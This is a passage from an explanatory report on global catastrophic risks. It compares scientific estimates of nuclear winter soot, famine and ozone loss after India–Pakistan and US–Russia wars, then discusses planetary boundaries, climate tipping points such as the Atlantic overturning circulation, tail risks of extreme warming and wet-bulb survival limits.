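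*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares the inputs used by two groups that studied the same war, in which each country explodes fifty 15-kiloton weapons, each about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's cities. Mills and colleagues (2014), from the Rutgers and Colorado group, assumed that each weapon would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and that rain would remove 20% of the soot as it rose, which gave them a total of 5 Tg of soot.

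Working backwards shows what has to burn. If 5 Tg is what remains after a loss of 20%, the fires must emit 6.25 Tg from 1,300 square kilometres, or nearly 5 kilograms of soot per square metre. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the burned material becomes soot. Then about 240 kilograms have to burn on every square metre:

100 × 13,000,000 m² × 240 kg/m² × 0.02 × 0.8 ≈ 5 billion kg = 5 Tg

The 240 kilograms are *F* × *B*, the fuel that burns. That is a lot of material, but a dense city with multi-storey buildings can hold it. Mills and colleagues relied on an earlier estimate, which inferred fuel from population density using data from rich countries and halved the results for poorer ones.

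The Los Alamos group did much more of the calculation from physics. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, and then passed the soot to a climate model. They used a suburb of Atlanta, Georgia, as the target because they had detailed data on its buildings and plants, and because the weapons laboratory was reluctant to simulate an attack on a foreign city.

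An Atlanta suburb has little to burn by comparison. The Rutgers climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues calculated that the simulated area held an average of 0.14 or 0.91 grams of fuel per square centimetre, depending on how much of it one counts. Putting the higher figure, equal to 9.1 kilograms per square metre, into the equation above and changing nothing else gives 0.19 Tg, a 26-fold drop.

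Yet the Los Alamos fires produced 3.7 Tg of soot, because *E* was set very high. Reisner and colleagues had no model of how soot forms, so they counted all the carbon in the burned fuel as soot to get an upper bound, although a real fire turns most of it into carbon dioxide. The two groups therefore start with fairly similar amounts of soot, but one assumes much more fuel and the other a much sootier fire.

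Their results diverge at *L*. Mills and colleagues placed their soot at a height of 9 to 13.5 kilometres, where sunlight warmed it and carried 60% to 70% of it into the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. Most of the soot in the Los Alamos plume stayed below 9 kilometres, and rain removed 78% within two months. If that share applies to the full 3.7 Tg, about 0.8 Tg remained.

| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
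|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 100 of 15 kilotons | 100 of 15 kilotons |
| Fuel per cm² | About 24 g burned, if 2% becomes soot | 0.14 or 0.91 g available |
| Soot from the fires | About 6 Tg, or 5 Tg after rain | 3.7 Tg |
| Starting height | 9–13.5 km | Mostly below 9 km |
| Time for the soot to fall to 37% | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
| Climate | Coldest surface temperatures in 1,000 years | Small cooling, detectable for up to five years |

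Both groups used the same climate model. When Reisner and colleagues started it with 5 Tg of soot at the greater height, they got roughly the cooling that earlier studies had found. This shows that the groups disagree about the fires and their smoke plumes.

### Would a bombed city burn like Hiroshima?

In a firestorm, many fires merge into one, and the rising column of hot air draws in wind from all sides. Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden had firestorms in the Second World War. Nagasaki did not, probably because of its hills, and Tokyo had a different kind of mass fire. Going by those cases, a firestorm needs at least 1.3 square kilometres on fire, half the buildings alight at once, light winds, and at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre.

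Robock and colleagues objected in 2019 that the Los Alamos simulation, with less than a quarter of that fuel, could not have produced a firestorm and so could not represent the worst case. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and colleagues agreed that their fire was not a firestorm. They ran additional simulations with more fuel, including two at 4 and 72 grams per square centimetre, and considered the objection resolved. They also argued that firestorms are unlikely in the dense centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. A blast would knock many of these down, and fires under the rubble would run short of oxygen and smoulder.

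The point about concrete is serious, since Hiroshima was built mostly of wood and may be a poor guide to modern Karachi. But it is hard to reconcile with the choice of an Atlanta suburb, which resembles neither city. Concrete buildings also contain furniture, plastics and fuel, and it is unclear how much of that would burn after a blast.

The two sides also disagreed about how long the simulation should run. Los Alamos simulated 40 minutes of burning, while the great fires of the war lasted for hours. Reisner and colleagues answered that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere leaves the fire early. They also rejected the criticism that their simulated wind was too strong, because its surface speed was 2.4 metres per second and a firestorm becomes unlikely at 3.6. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) notes that wind speed helps determine whether a mass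 fire becomes a firestorm, which lofts smoke much higher, and that most global studies don't model this and instead start with a fixed amount of smoke at a fixed height.

A third group, Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues at Livermore, tested the effect of fuel directly in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). They simulated smoke plumes from fires of different strengths and fed the soot into a separate climate model. With 1 gram of fuel burned per square centimetre, the soot stayed in the lower atmosphere, where weather occurs, and had no effect on the global climate. With 16 grams and 100 simultaneous fires resembling past firestorms, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. It reduced sunlight for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

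Setting the fuel figures side by side shows how much hangs on them:

| Fuel (g/cm²) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| 0.14 or 0.91 | Los Alamos simulation, 2018 |
| 1 | Livermore's weak fire, no global effect |
| 4 | Minimum for a firestorm |
| 12–47 | Estimates for wartime Hamburg |
| 16 | Livermore's strong fire, cooling for about 4 years |
| 72 | Near the top of the range estimated for South Asian cities |

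Livermore's result matches Los Alamos's for a city with little to burn and, at least in direction, Rutgers's for a city with a lot. The result changes somewhere between 1 and 16 grams, so good measurements of the burnable material in Indian and Pakistani cities could settle much of the disagreement. The Livermore result also assumes that all 100 weapons start such fires, although only the Hiroshima bomb did so of the two dropped on Japan.

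### The heat that water releases

The Los Alamos simulation used dry air, so it left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud. This heat makes rising air climb higher, which is how thunderstorms grow. Robock and colleagues thought the simulation had therefore omitted a major source of lift, and pointed to the 2017 wildfires in British Columbia, whose storm clouds carried smoke into the stratosphere. Reisner and colleagues agreed that the matter needed more research.

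Later calculations support Robock on this point. Without help from condensation, a plume would have to be about 60°C hotter than the surrounding air at a height of one kilometre to reach the tropical stratosphere, but plumes from simulated city fires are only 20 to 30°C hotter. In a rerun of a fire like the one at Los Alamos, the smoke stopped at about 5 kilometres in dry air but rose to 12 kilometres, the base of the stratosphere in that model, when the relative humidity was 70%. Any humidity above about 50% was enough. In the Livermore model, too, soot collected at about 15 kilometres in moist air, but at about 8 kilometres when the researchers switched off the heat of condensation.

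But water also makes rain, and the rerun did not include the soot that rain would wash out. The 20% loss that Mills and colleagues assumed comes from laboratory work and wildfires, and a cloud over a burning city might remove much more. The low plume is therefore the weakest part of the Los Alamos result, but no one yet knows how much soot would remain in the plume as it rose.

Wildfires have confirmed how smoke behaves once it reaches the stratosphere. Smoke from the fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 absorbed sunlight, warmed the air around it, rose higher and stayed for months. Those fires lofted at most 0.02 Tg of soot, at least 250 times less than the 5 Tg in the smallest of the standard war scenarios.

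### How cold, and for how long

In the Rutgers group's simulations, 5 Tg of soot would cool the world's croplands by up to 1.5°C and 150 Tg by up to 14.8°C. Thirty times as much soot causes only about ten times the cooling, because each additional tonne has less sunlight left to block. The first few teragrams therefore cause the most cooling per tonne, and a war smaller than the largest scenario can still be disastrous.

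The 150 Tg case represents a full-scale war between the United States and Russia. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) simulated it with two climate models in *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*. In both models, the Earth's average surface temperature fell by more than 8°C. For comparison, it was about 5°C lower than today during the last ice age. In the newer model, soot particles clump together and fall out of the atmosphere sooner, but the cooling was no milder.

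Even 5 Tg of soot would do damage that the average temperature doesn't show. In the simulations by Mills and colleagues, frost shortened growing seasons by up to 40 days in the second to fifth years after the war. The upper ocean took decades to regain the heat it lost, so the surface stayed cool after most of the soot had gone.

University of Exeter researchers have since used a different climate model to study a war in Europe. Their *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* (2026) reports that a small nuclear conflict on the border would cool the Northern Hemisphere by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of around 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States. The disruption would last about six years. The team also tracked radioactive material attached to the soot, which most studies of nuclear winter ignore, and found that about 40% of the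 long-lived material would fall in the Southern Hemisphere.

The Exeter study adds support for what was already well supported: where soot would go and how the weather would respond. It can't settle whether fires would put the soot into the upper atmosphere, because a global climate model is far too coarse to simulate a burning city.

### From lost harvests to famine

The estimates of 2 billion and 5 billion deaths come from a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, which traced the effects of soot from the climate to the food supply. For six amounts of soot, they fed the resulting temperature, rain and sunlight into a model of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and the changes in the ocean into a model of fisheries. Then they calculated how much food each country would have in the second year after the war, when its food stores would be empty.

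| Soot | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kt | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kt | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kt | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
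| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kt | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between the United States, its allies and Russia, with attacks on China as well. The percentages are shares of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010. Journalists usually quote "more than 2 billion" deaths for an India–Pakistan war without adding that this would take at least 250 weapons of 100 kilotons, each nearly seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Los Alamos and Livermore examined the war in the first row. Even with the Rutgers group's soot estimate, famine after that war would kill less than the 10% of humanity that forecasters usually require for a global catastrophe, though the war in the second row would pass that threshold.

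Distance from the fighting offers little protection. In the 37 Tg case, food supplies fall by about 5% in India and 12% in Pakistan, but by 60% in the United States, 75% in China and 88% in Russia. Crops in the north already grow close to the limit of cold that they can stand. (These figures leave out the destruction of farms, roads and ports in the countries at war.)

Xia and colleagues had to make assumptions about how people would behave, and the death tolls are very sensitive to them:

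- International trade in food stops completely.
- People eat half of the grain that would have gone to livestock, and the animals get the rest.
- Within each country, as many people as possible receive 1,911 kilocalories a day, and everyone else receives nothing.
- Farmers don't switch to hardier crops, move to warmer land or build greenhouses, and nobody produces food that needs little sunlight.

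The ban on trade may matter most, and it probably causes much of the famine in the cases with the least soot. In the same model, stopping trade with no war or soot would leave about 5% of people, some 350 million, without enough food. The figure for the 5 Tg case is lower, at 255 million, only because people in that case eat some of the grain that would have fed animals.

At the other extreme, Xia and colleagues assumed that people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food evenly around the world. Under those assumptions, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg of soot. The same harvest could therefore lead to 2.5 billion deaths or none. Neither outcome is likely. Governments restrict exports in far smaller crises, but a complete and lasting halt to trade would require every exporter to refuse every buyer, including rich neighbours and military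 allies.

With 150 Tg of soot, there would not be enough food for everyone even if countries shared it. Crop production falls by around 90% in the third and fourth years, and most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people. Australia does better because its wheat tolerates the cold in the model, and New Zealand also suffers less than most countries, so both come up in discussions of who would survive.

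Some omissions make the estimates too low. The model leaves out radioactive contamination, the loss of pollinators, and shortages of fuel, fertiliser and irrigation water. It also treats winter wheat like spring wheat, although winter wheat would face colder weather. The size of the war determines whether these gaps outweigh the pessimistic assumptions about trade and adaptation. With 5 or 16 Tg of soot, people would have enough food and time to prevent many of the deaths if they cooperated. With 150 Tg, shortages of fuel and fertiliser would affect societies that had already lost most of their harvest.

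The Los Alamos and Livermore simulations cover 100 small weapons over South Asia, so they don't show that a larger war would be mild. A 100-kiloton weapon sets a much larger area on fire. Smoke also has less far to climb over northern Europe, where the stratosphere begins at about 11 kilometres, compared with 16 to 19 over much of India and Pakistan. Suppose, very roughly, that the Los Alamos result reduced the soot from a US–Russian war in the same proportion as it did for the small war, from 5 Tg to 0.8. That would still leave 24 Tg, close to the scenario in which 1.4 billion people have no food. Even if accepted in full, the Los Alamos result is grounds for dismissing nuclear winter only after a small regional war, and dismissing it after a large one would take a separate argument.

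Another reason to doubt the scenario behind the 150 Tg figure is that it assumes 4,400 weapons aimed at cities and industry. New START allowed the United States and Russia to deploy 3,100 between them, and military planners also target rural missile silos and bases, where there is less to burn.

### More ultraviolet light

Soot in the stratosphere heats the air there and speeds up reactions that destroy ozone, which shields the ground from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. As chemists have improved their models, the estimated loss after a 5 Tg war has grown from about 25% of the world's ozone to about 40%. After a 150 Tg war, the loss might reach 75%. The smoke blocks ultraviolet light at first, but as it clears, the ultraviolet index in the tropics could pass 35. The World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme.

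In *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimated how this would affect skin cancer rates in the United States, China and Russia. A 5 Tg war would cause 5,300 to 9,800 extra deaths within 10 to 15 years and up to 75,000 over the following century, since damage from a few years of strong sunlight raises a person's risk for life. A 150 Tg war would instead prevent about 8,500 deaths in the first 15 years, because the smoke would block sunlight.

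Both calculations assume that nobody dies of hunger and that people spend as much time outdoors as before. Even so, 75,000 deaths over a century are far fewer than the 255 million people whom the same war might leave without food. Xu and colleagues say that skin cancer would not dominate the death toll. Ultraviolet damage to crops could matter far more, but they have not yet quantified it.

### Weapons laboratories and their critics

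Ross thinks the scientists' employers help explain the split. Los Alamos and Livermore belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is in charge of American warheads and paid for both laboratories' studies. If a successful first strike would starve the country that launched it, there is little sense in a strategy that depends on being able to strike first, or in some of the weapons built for it. Ross says the laboratories' scientists work apart from their university colleagues and call them "the nuclear winter community", as if they were a faction.

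The laboratories' answer is mainly technical. Reisner and colleagues say their study was the first to use the physics of fire to model how soot forms and rises, whereas others had assumed how much soot there would be and how high it would go. That is an advance, even though their model treats soot crudely and leaves out moisture. Manvendra Dubey, a Los Alamos scientist, told a National Academies committee in 2023 that the subject has consequences for national security and that scientists should be "very even handed" about it. Ross sees a political motive in his remarks, but a person could make them in good faith.

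The university researchers have commitments of their own. Teller's allies accused Sagan's side of playing politics in the 1980s, and Ross accepts that neither side was neutral. *New investigations into human and environmental impacts from nuclear war using WACCM* (Bardeen, Toon and colleagues, 2019) lists the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation with an interest in global catastrophic risks, as the funder of the joint Rutgers and Colorado work. The Arms Control Association published Ross's own article on its website.

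Livermore's result is the best evidence against the idea that researchers simply find what their funders want. It came from a weapons laboratory with NNSA money, and it found that 100 firestorms would cool the Earth. Interests may well influence which city a group simulates burning and which complications it leaves for later. But other researchers discovered that the Los Alamos simulation left out moisture by checking its physics, and they would have found this no matter who had paid for the work.

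### The National Academies and the UN panel

Congress asked for an independent review, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The report proposes four scenarios for future research: a single detonation, a regional war with 150 warheads, an exchange of 400, and a war between major powers with 2,000. The committee assumed that countries would use about half of their arsenals and keep the rest to deter others. Its largest war therefore has fewer than half as many weapons as the war used for the 150 Tg estimate, and its regional war has fewer than any of the India–Pakistan wars that produce 16 Tg or more.

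The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say how any of its four war scenarios would affect the climate. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, but know much less about how countries would use their weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Uncertainty grows with each step from the use of weapons to the effects on society. The National Academies point out the paradox that governments most need answers about the steps scientists understand least.

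Uncertainty in the soot equation grows quickly. Suppose the number of weapons is known, but each of the other five inputs could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If all five errors push the soot estimate in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 32. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error is a factor of nearly five. That is about the difference between 1 and 5 Tg of soot, or between 5 and 25 Tg. In the tables of Xia and colleagues, going from 5 to 25 Tg raises the share of humanity left without food from 4% to about 20%.

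To narrow the range, the committee wants several groups to run the same scenarios and compare results, as climate scientists have done for decades. It also calls for better maps of what cities contain and better models of how they burn, and it asks the NNSA to coordinate the mapping and bring experts together to write the scenarios. These requests are sensible, but they would give the agency at the centre of Ross's complaint a large say in the two inputs that matter most. The comparison will therefore persuade critics only if outsiders can see and change the assumptions.

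The next assessment is due in 2027 from the United Nations' Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, and will cover the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war at local, regional and planetary scale. The UN last studied the environmental effects in 1988, when the arsenals were several times larger and nobody could simulate a burning city.

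## Environmental collapse: limits, tipping points and extreme warming

Soot from a nuclear war would change the climate within weeks and mostly clear within a decade or two. Other environmental damage builds up over decades or centuries, and nobody could name the day on which it became a collapse. Writers also use "environmental collapse" for four different things:

- People push some measure, such as the amount of carbon dioxide (CO₂) in the air, past the level that researchers consider safe.
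- Part of the Earth system passes a tipping point and keeps changing by itself.
- Forests, reefs or fisheries stop functioning, and the people who relied on them lose food, water or protection from storms.
- The planet becomes too hot for people to live on.

Only the last of these would in itself mean extinction. The others could kill very few people or very many, and humanity can cross a safe limit without anyone noticing.

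### Setting a planetary boundary

In 2009 the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström and 28 colleagues proposed safe limits, which they called *planetary boundaries*, for nine processes that keep the Earth stable. They based the limits on conditions in the Holocene, the mild period of about 11,700 years in which people developed farming and built cities. Denton and Rockström call it the only state of the Earth known to support human development in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026). That is true of farming societies, though small bands of hunters also lived through the ice ages.

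For each process, researchers choose one or two measurable quantities, called *control variables*. They estimate the range in which serious harm might begin and put the boundary at the cautious end. A zone of rising risk starts at the boundary, followed by a zone of high risk.

For climate, one control variable is the concentration of CO₂, in parts per million (ppm). Rockström and his colleagues found that, in the distant past, the planet was largely free of ice until CO₂ fell to between 350 and 550 ppm. They set the boundary at 350 ppm, which the atmosphere passed in the late 1980s. The other variable is *radiative forcing*, the extra heating that human activity has caused, in watts per square metre.

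| Control variable | Before industry | Boundary | High risk above | Recent level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ | 280 ppm | 350 ppm | 450 ppm | 423 ppm |
| Radiative forcing | 0 | 1 W/m² | 1.5 W/m² | Nearly 3 W/m² |

*Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*, Down To Earth's article on the 2025 assessment, gives the CO₂ concentration as 423 ppm. The climate is still in the zone of rising risk when measured by CO₂ alone, but it is far into the high-risk zone when measured by radiative forcing, and researchers rate it as high risk.

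### Seven out of nine

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research counts the crossed planetary boundaries each year, and its Planetary Health Check (2026) puts the number at seven of nine. Four are in the high-risk zone, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*: climate, the living world, the flows of nitrogen and phosphorus from fertiliser, and synthetic substances such as plastics. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidity are in the zone of rising risk. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles remain within their limits.

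The German broadcaster DW gives the earlier counts as three in 2009, four in 2015 and six in 2023. Part of that rise reflects better measurement rather than environmental decline. Researchers had no limit for synthetic substances until 2022, and they changed how they measured fresh water at about the same time. Those two changes account for the rise from four to six.

The Breakthrough Institute argued in 2012 that six of the nine processes, including land use, fresh water and nitrogen, have no known global threshold. Too much fertiliser can deplete the oxygen in a lake or a stretch of coast, but nobody has identified a global amount that would change the state of the whole planet. Similarly, the ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued in 2018 that there was no evidence for a safe global rate of extinction, and feared that naming one would encourage people to destroy nature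 right up to the limit.

Rockström and his colleagues replied that they had never claimed a global tipping point for every boundary. Their 2009 paper did separate the processes that might have one, such as climate and ocean acidity, from slower ones that weaken the planet's ability to absorb shocks. The reply is fair, but if only some boundaries might mark tipping points, the headline count of seven can't measure how close humanity is to a catastrophe, and it is more useful as a list of processes to investigate.

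### How a system tips

A tipping point depends on *feedback*, in which a change causes more of the same change. Suppose that each degree of warming leads to a further fraction *f* of a degree. That warming causes some more, and so on, and the series adds up to

total change = initial change / (1 − *f*)

If *f* is 0.5, the feedback doubles the initial change and then stops. As *f* approaches 1, the total change grows without limit, and at 1 or above the change continues without an outside push. In real systems *f* varies, so they may respond gently for a long time and then reach a point where the feedback sustains the change by itself. The change ends when the system settles into a new state, for example when there is no ice left to melt.

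As Greenland's ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster. In the Amazon, trees return rainwater to the air and the wind carries it to other trees, so losing forest in one place dries out forest elsewhere.

*Earth System Tipping Points and Risks* (Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a system can tip. Gradual change can carry it past its threshold. A random shock can tip it before it reaches that threshold, as a marine heatwave can do to a reef already near its limit. A change can also tip a system by happening faster than the system can adjust, even if the same change would be harmless at a slower pace.

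The table combines the newest threshold estimates with timescales from a 2022 review in *Science* by David Armstrong McKay and others. Temperatures refer to global warming above pre-industrial levels, which is now about 1.3 to 1.4°C.

| System | Estimated threshold | Time for the change to play out |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water corals | 1.2°C | About 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | Possibly just above 1.5°C (2022 range: 0.8–3°C) | About 10,000 years, at least 1,000 |
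| Amazon rainforest | About 3.5°C from warming alone (2–6°C), perhaps 1.5°C with deforestation | About 100 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | About 4°C (1.4–8°C), disputed | About 50 years, perhaps 15 to 300 |

Corals have the worst outlook. The Planetary Security Initiative's *Report by the University of Exeter, Global Tipping Points October 2025* notes that the bleaching of 2023 to 2025 hit more than 80% of the world's reefs, and that holding warming at 1.5°C would not keep them functioning as ecosystems. The Greenland figure comes from the Potsdam Institute's *Bleaching, Melting, Slowing*, and the lower Amazon figure from Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

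The last column matters as much as the middle one. Greenland holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 7 metres. If it all melted over 10,000 years, the sea would rise by less than a millimetre a year. Over 1,000 years, it would rise by about 7 millimetres a year, roughly double the present rate from all causes. Either would eventually submerge many of the world's major cities, but people could see it coming and move.

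Abrams and colleagues point out that a slow system which has crossed its threshold may still recover if temperatures fall back soon enough. This matters now because the world is certain to pass 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) announced in October 2026 that warming will peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C even on the best path still open, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Much of Greenland's ice might survive a few decades above the threshold, but the reefs would not.

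### Does the Atlantic circulation have a threshold?

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the north, the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. If the flow weakens, it brings less salt north, the fresher water sinks less easily, and the flow weakens further. A collapse would chill north-western Europe and shift tropical rains.

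The usual estimate of 4°C assumes that the circulation fails at a certain temperature. René van Westen and colleagues at Utrecht University tested this by running one climate model three times. Each time they raised CO₂ from its pre-industrial level to about four times as much, but at different speeds. Portfolio's *Túl gyorsan melegszik a klíma?* (2026) gives the results:

| Rise in CO₂ per year | Length of run | What happened |
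|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ppm | 1,750 years | Stable, even at 5.5°C |
| 2.5 ppm | 350 years | Collapse began at 2.02°C |
| 5 ppm | 175 years | Collapse began at 1.99°C |

Fast warming heats the surface long before it reaches the deep ocean, so the surface water becomes too light to sink. Slow warming gives the Atlantic time to become saltier through evaporation and sea-ice retreat, which keeps the surface water heavy enough to sink. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor*, the team puts the critical warming rate at around 0.3°C per decade, a rate the world is already approaching. In the team's earlier simulations with realistic emissions, the circulation tipped around 2060.

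If their model is right, current policies probably lead to a collapse this century. A study from the Danish Meteorological Institute, described in UA.News' *Model found no point of no return for AMOC collapse*, got a very different result with another model. In that model, 7°C of warming cut the flow from about 17 million cubic metres a second to 6 million, but the flow weakened gradually and began to recover as soon as temperatures fell.

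In June 2026, 61 specialists met to discuss whether the Atlantic circulation could collapse. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* that the specialists broadly agreed the circulation will weaken but disagreed about whether it can tip under realistic warming. They also disagreed about whether it has already weakened, since direct measurements go back only about 20 years. They judged that statistical warning signs, such as slower recovery from small disturbances, are not yet fit for real-world use. That judgment undercuts a much-quoted 2023 paper by Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen, who used such signs to predict a collapse around the middle of the century.

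Nobody has a sound probability for an AMOC collapse. A single threshold of 4°C may be the wrong idea, and if the risk depends on how fast the planet warms, slower warming would lower it even if the final temperature stayed the same.

### Losing ecosystems without losing humanity

People depend on other species for pollination, clean water, fertile soil and fish. David Obura, who chairs the main international panel on biodiversity, wants the risk of several ecosystems collapsing together to be at the centre of world politics. In the Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025), he calls it a matter of "greater existential importance than short-term economic or financial concerns". He ranks the risk above a recession there, but does not say it could cause human extinction.

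There is little evidence that biodiversity loss could cause human extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a literature survey by Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza, who found growing scepticism that it threatens humanity's existence. Kareiva and Carranza thought civilisation would survive anything short of an unlikely extreme, such as the loss of 90% of biodiversity. Farming explains much of this resilience, because a handful of crops supply most of the world's calories and the main cereals are pollinated by wind or pollinate themselves. But relying on so few crops is a weakness if one disease or bad season hits several of them at once.

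Toby Ord also worries that environmental damage may pose threats nobody has thought of. No one can quantify that risk, but it is a sensible argument for more research.

### The odds of 4 and 6 degrees

How hot the planet gets depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit and how strongly the climate responds. Scientists sum up the response as *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO₂. If *S* is the sensitivity and *C* the concentration, then roughly

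eventual warming = *S* × log₂(*C* / 280)

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the science for governments, considers 2.5 to 4°C the likely range for *S*, with 3°C as its best estimate. Multiplying the two unknowns gives a wide spread:

| Concentration (including other gases) | *S* = 2.5°C | *S* = 3°C | *S* = 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 ppm | 2.5°C | 3°C | 4°C |
| 700 ppm | 3.3°C | 4°C | 5.3°C |
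| 1,120 ppm | 5°C | 6°C | 8°C |

The full warming takes centuries because the oceans heat up slowly, so warming in 2100 will be lower than these figures for the same concentration.

Current projections of warming by 2100 agree closely. UNEP expects 2.8°C under current policies, or 2.1°C if countries also meet all their pledges and net-zero targets. Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project, expects 2.7°C, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. An earlier UN report projected 2.6°C, according to *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal ‘in the next few years’* (Borenstein, 2026).

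Projections of 4°C or more are rarer. Peiran Liu and Adrian Raftery (2021) extended past trends in population, wealth and emissions per dollar, and got a median warming of 2.8°C by 2100, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 3.9°C. That leaves a little under a 5% chance of exceeding 4°C.

The chance of 6°C depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve that an analyst draws through the same few points. For illustration, take 2.7°C as the middle estimate and suppose there is a 16% chance of exceeding 3.4°C. Three reasonable-looking curves then give:

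| Shape of the upper tail | Above 4°C | Above 6°C |
|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 3% | About 1 in 800,000 |
| Lognormal curve, somewhat skewed | 4% | About 1 in 4,000 |
| "Fat" tail that falls with the cube of the temperature | 10% | 3% |

The estimates for 4°C differ by a factor of three, and those for 6°C by a factor of more than 20,000. Observations provide little evidence about which curve is right, because the planet has not come close to this much warming since measurements began.

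Feedbacks give a physical reason to expect some skew in estimates of warming. Doubling CO₂ would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C with no feedbacks. If the feedback factor *f* is 0.6, the warming becomes 1.2 / (1 − 0.6), or 3°C. Lowering *f* by 0.2 reduces the warming to 2°C, but raising it by 0.2 increases the warming to 6°C. Symmetrical uncertainty about *f* therefore skews the range of possible warming toward higher temperatures. Most of the uncertainty about feedbacks comes from clouds. Freeman Dyson was right that models handle clouds poorly, but that isn't reassuring, because the errors could go either way.

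ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a modelling study in which low clouds over the oceans break up at around 1,300 ppm of CO₂, adding another 8°C of warming. The modellers stress how uncertain this result is. If CO₂ kept rising at its recent rate of about 2.5 ppm a year, it would take some 350 years to reach that level.

Even the ordinary risks are large by the standards of other fields. Abrams and colleagues note that European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a loss expected once in 200 years, and that nuclear plants must withstand hazards expected once in 10,000 years. By comparison, UNEP's best remaining path has a one-in-three chance of warming peaking above 1.8°C.

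### Weitzman's fat tail and Nordhaus's reply

In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that unlikely, extreme warming could outweigh everything else in the economics of climate change. Expected damage is the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. If each further degree of warming is half as likely as the one before but three times as harmful, it adds 1.5 times as much to the sum, which grows without limit. If each further degree is instead a quarter as likely but still three times as harmful, it adds only three-quarters as much, and the sum approaches a finite limit.

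The size of the risk therefore depends on whether probability falls faster than harm rises. Weitzman argued that it may not. Nobody knows the true spread of possible outcomes, and estimating it from limited data produces a fat tail even if the underlying distribution is normal. In his model, the value of extra income also rises without limit as people approach having nothing. Together, these assumptions imply that society should give up almost everything to avoid a catastrophe, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

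William Nordhaus of Yale, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. If losing everything is infinitely bad, society should also spend without limit on preventing asteroid strikes and every other tiny chance of ruin, which nobody thinks sensible. He also objected that people would learn as temperatures rose and change course. In his own climate model, a catastrophe occurred only when the climate was very sensitive, damages were very high and there was no effective policy.

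Nordhaus was right about the infinity. The fat-tailed curve in the table above also gives a 0.4% chance of 12°C by 2100, far more warming than any climate model projects under current policies, so the tail must have a physical limit. Weitzman accepted that some ceiling on the losses is reasonable. But the answer then depends on where an economist sets the ceiling, which in effect puts a value on civilisation, and even with finite losses, a 3% chance of 6°C would dominate most calculations. Learning also helps less than Nordhaus suggested, because CO₂ stays in the air for centuries and people might recognise that the climate is very sensitive only after they had emitted too much.

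### Too hot to survive

People cool themselves by sweating, which works only if the air is dry enough for sweat to evaporate. Scientists measure the combined effect of heat and humidity with the *wet-bulb temperature*, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a damp cloth. Once it reaches about 35°C, the temperature of human skin, even a healthy person sitting in the shade with plenty of water can no longer lose heat and will die within hours. In experiments at Pennsylvania State University, young adults began to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C, so the practical limit is lower.

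Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber found in 2010 that some regions would start to pass 35°C with about 7°C of global warming, and that 11 to 12°C of warming would spread such conditions across most of the land where people now live. Since then, weather stations in Pakistan and around the Persian Gulf have recorded 35°C for an hour or two at a time.

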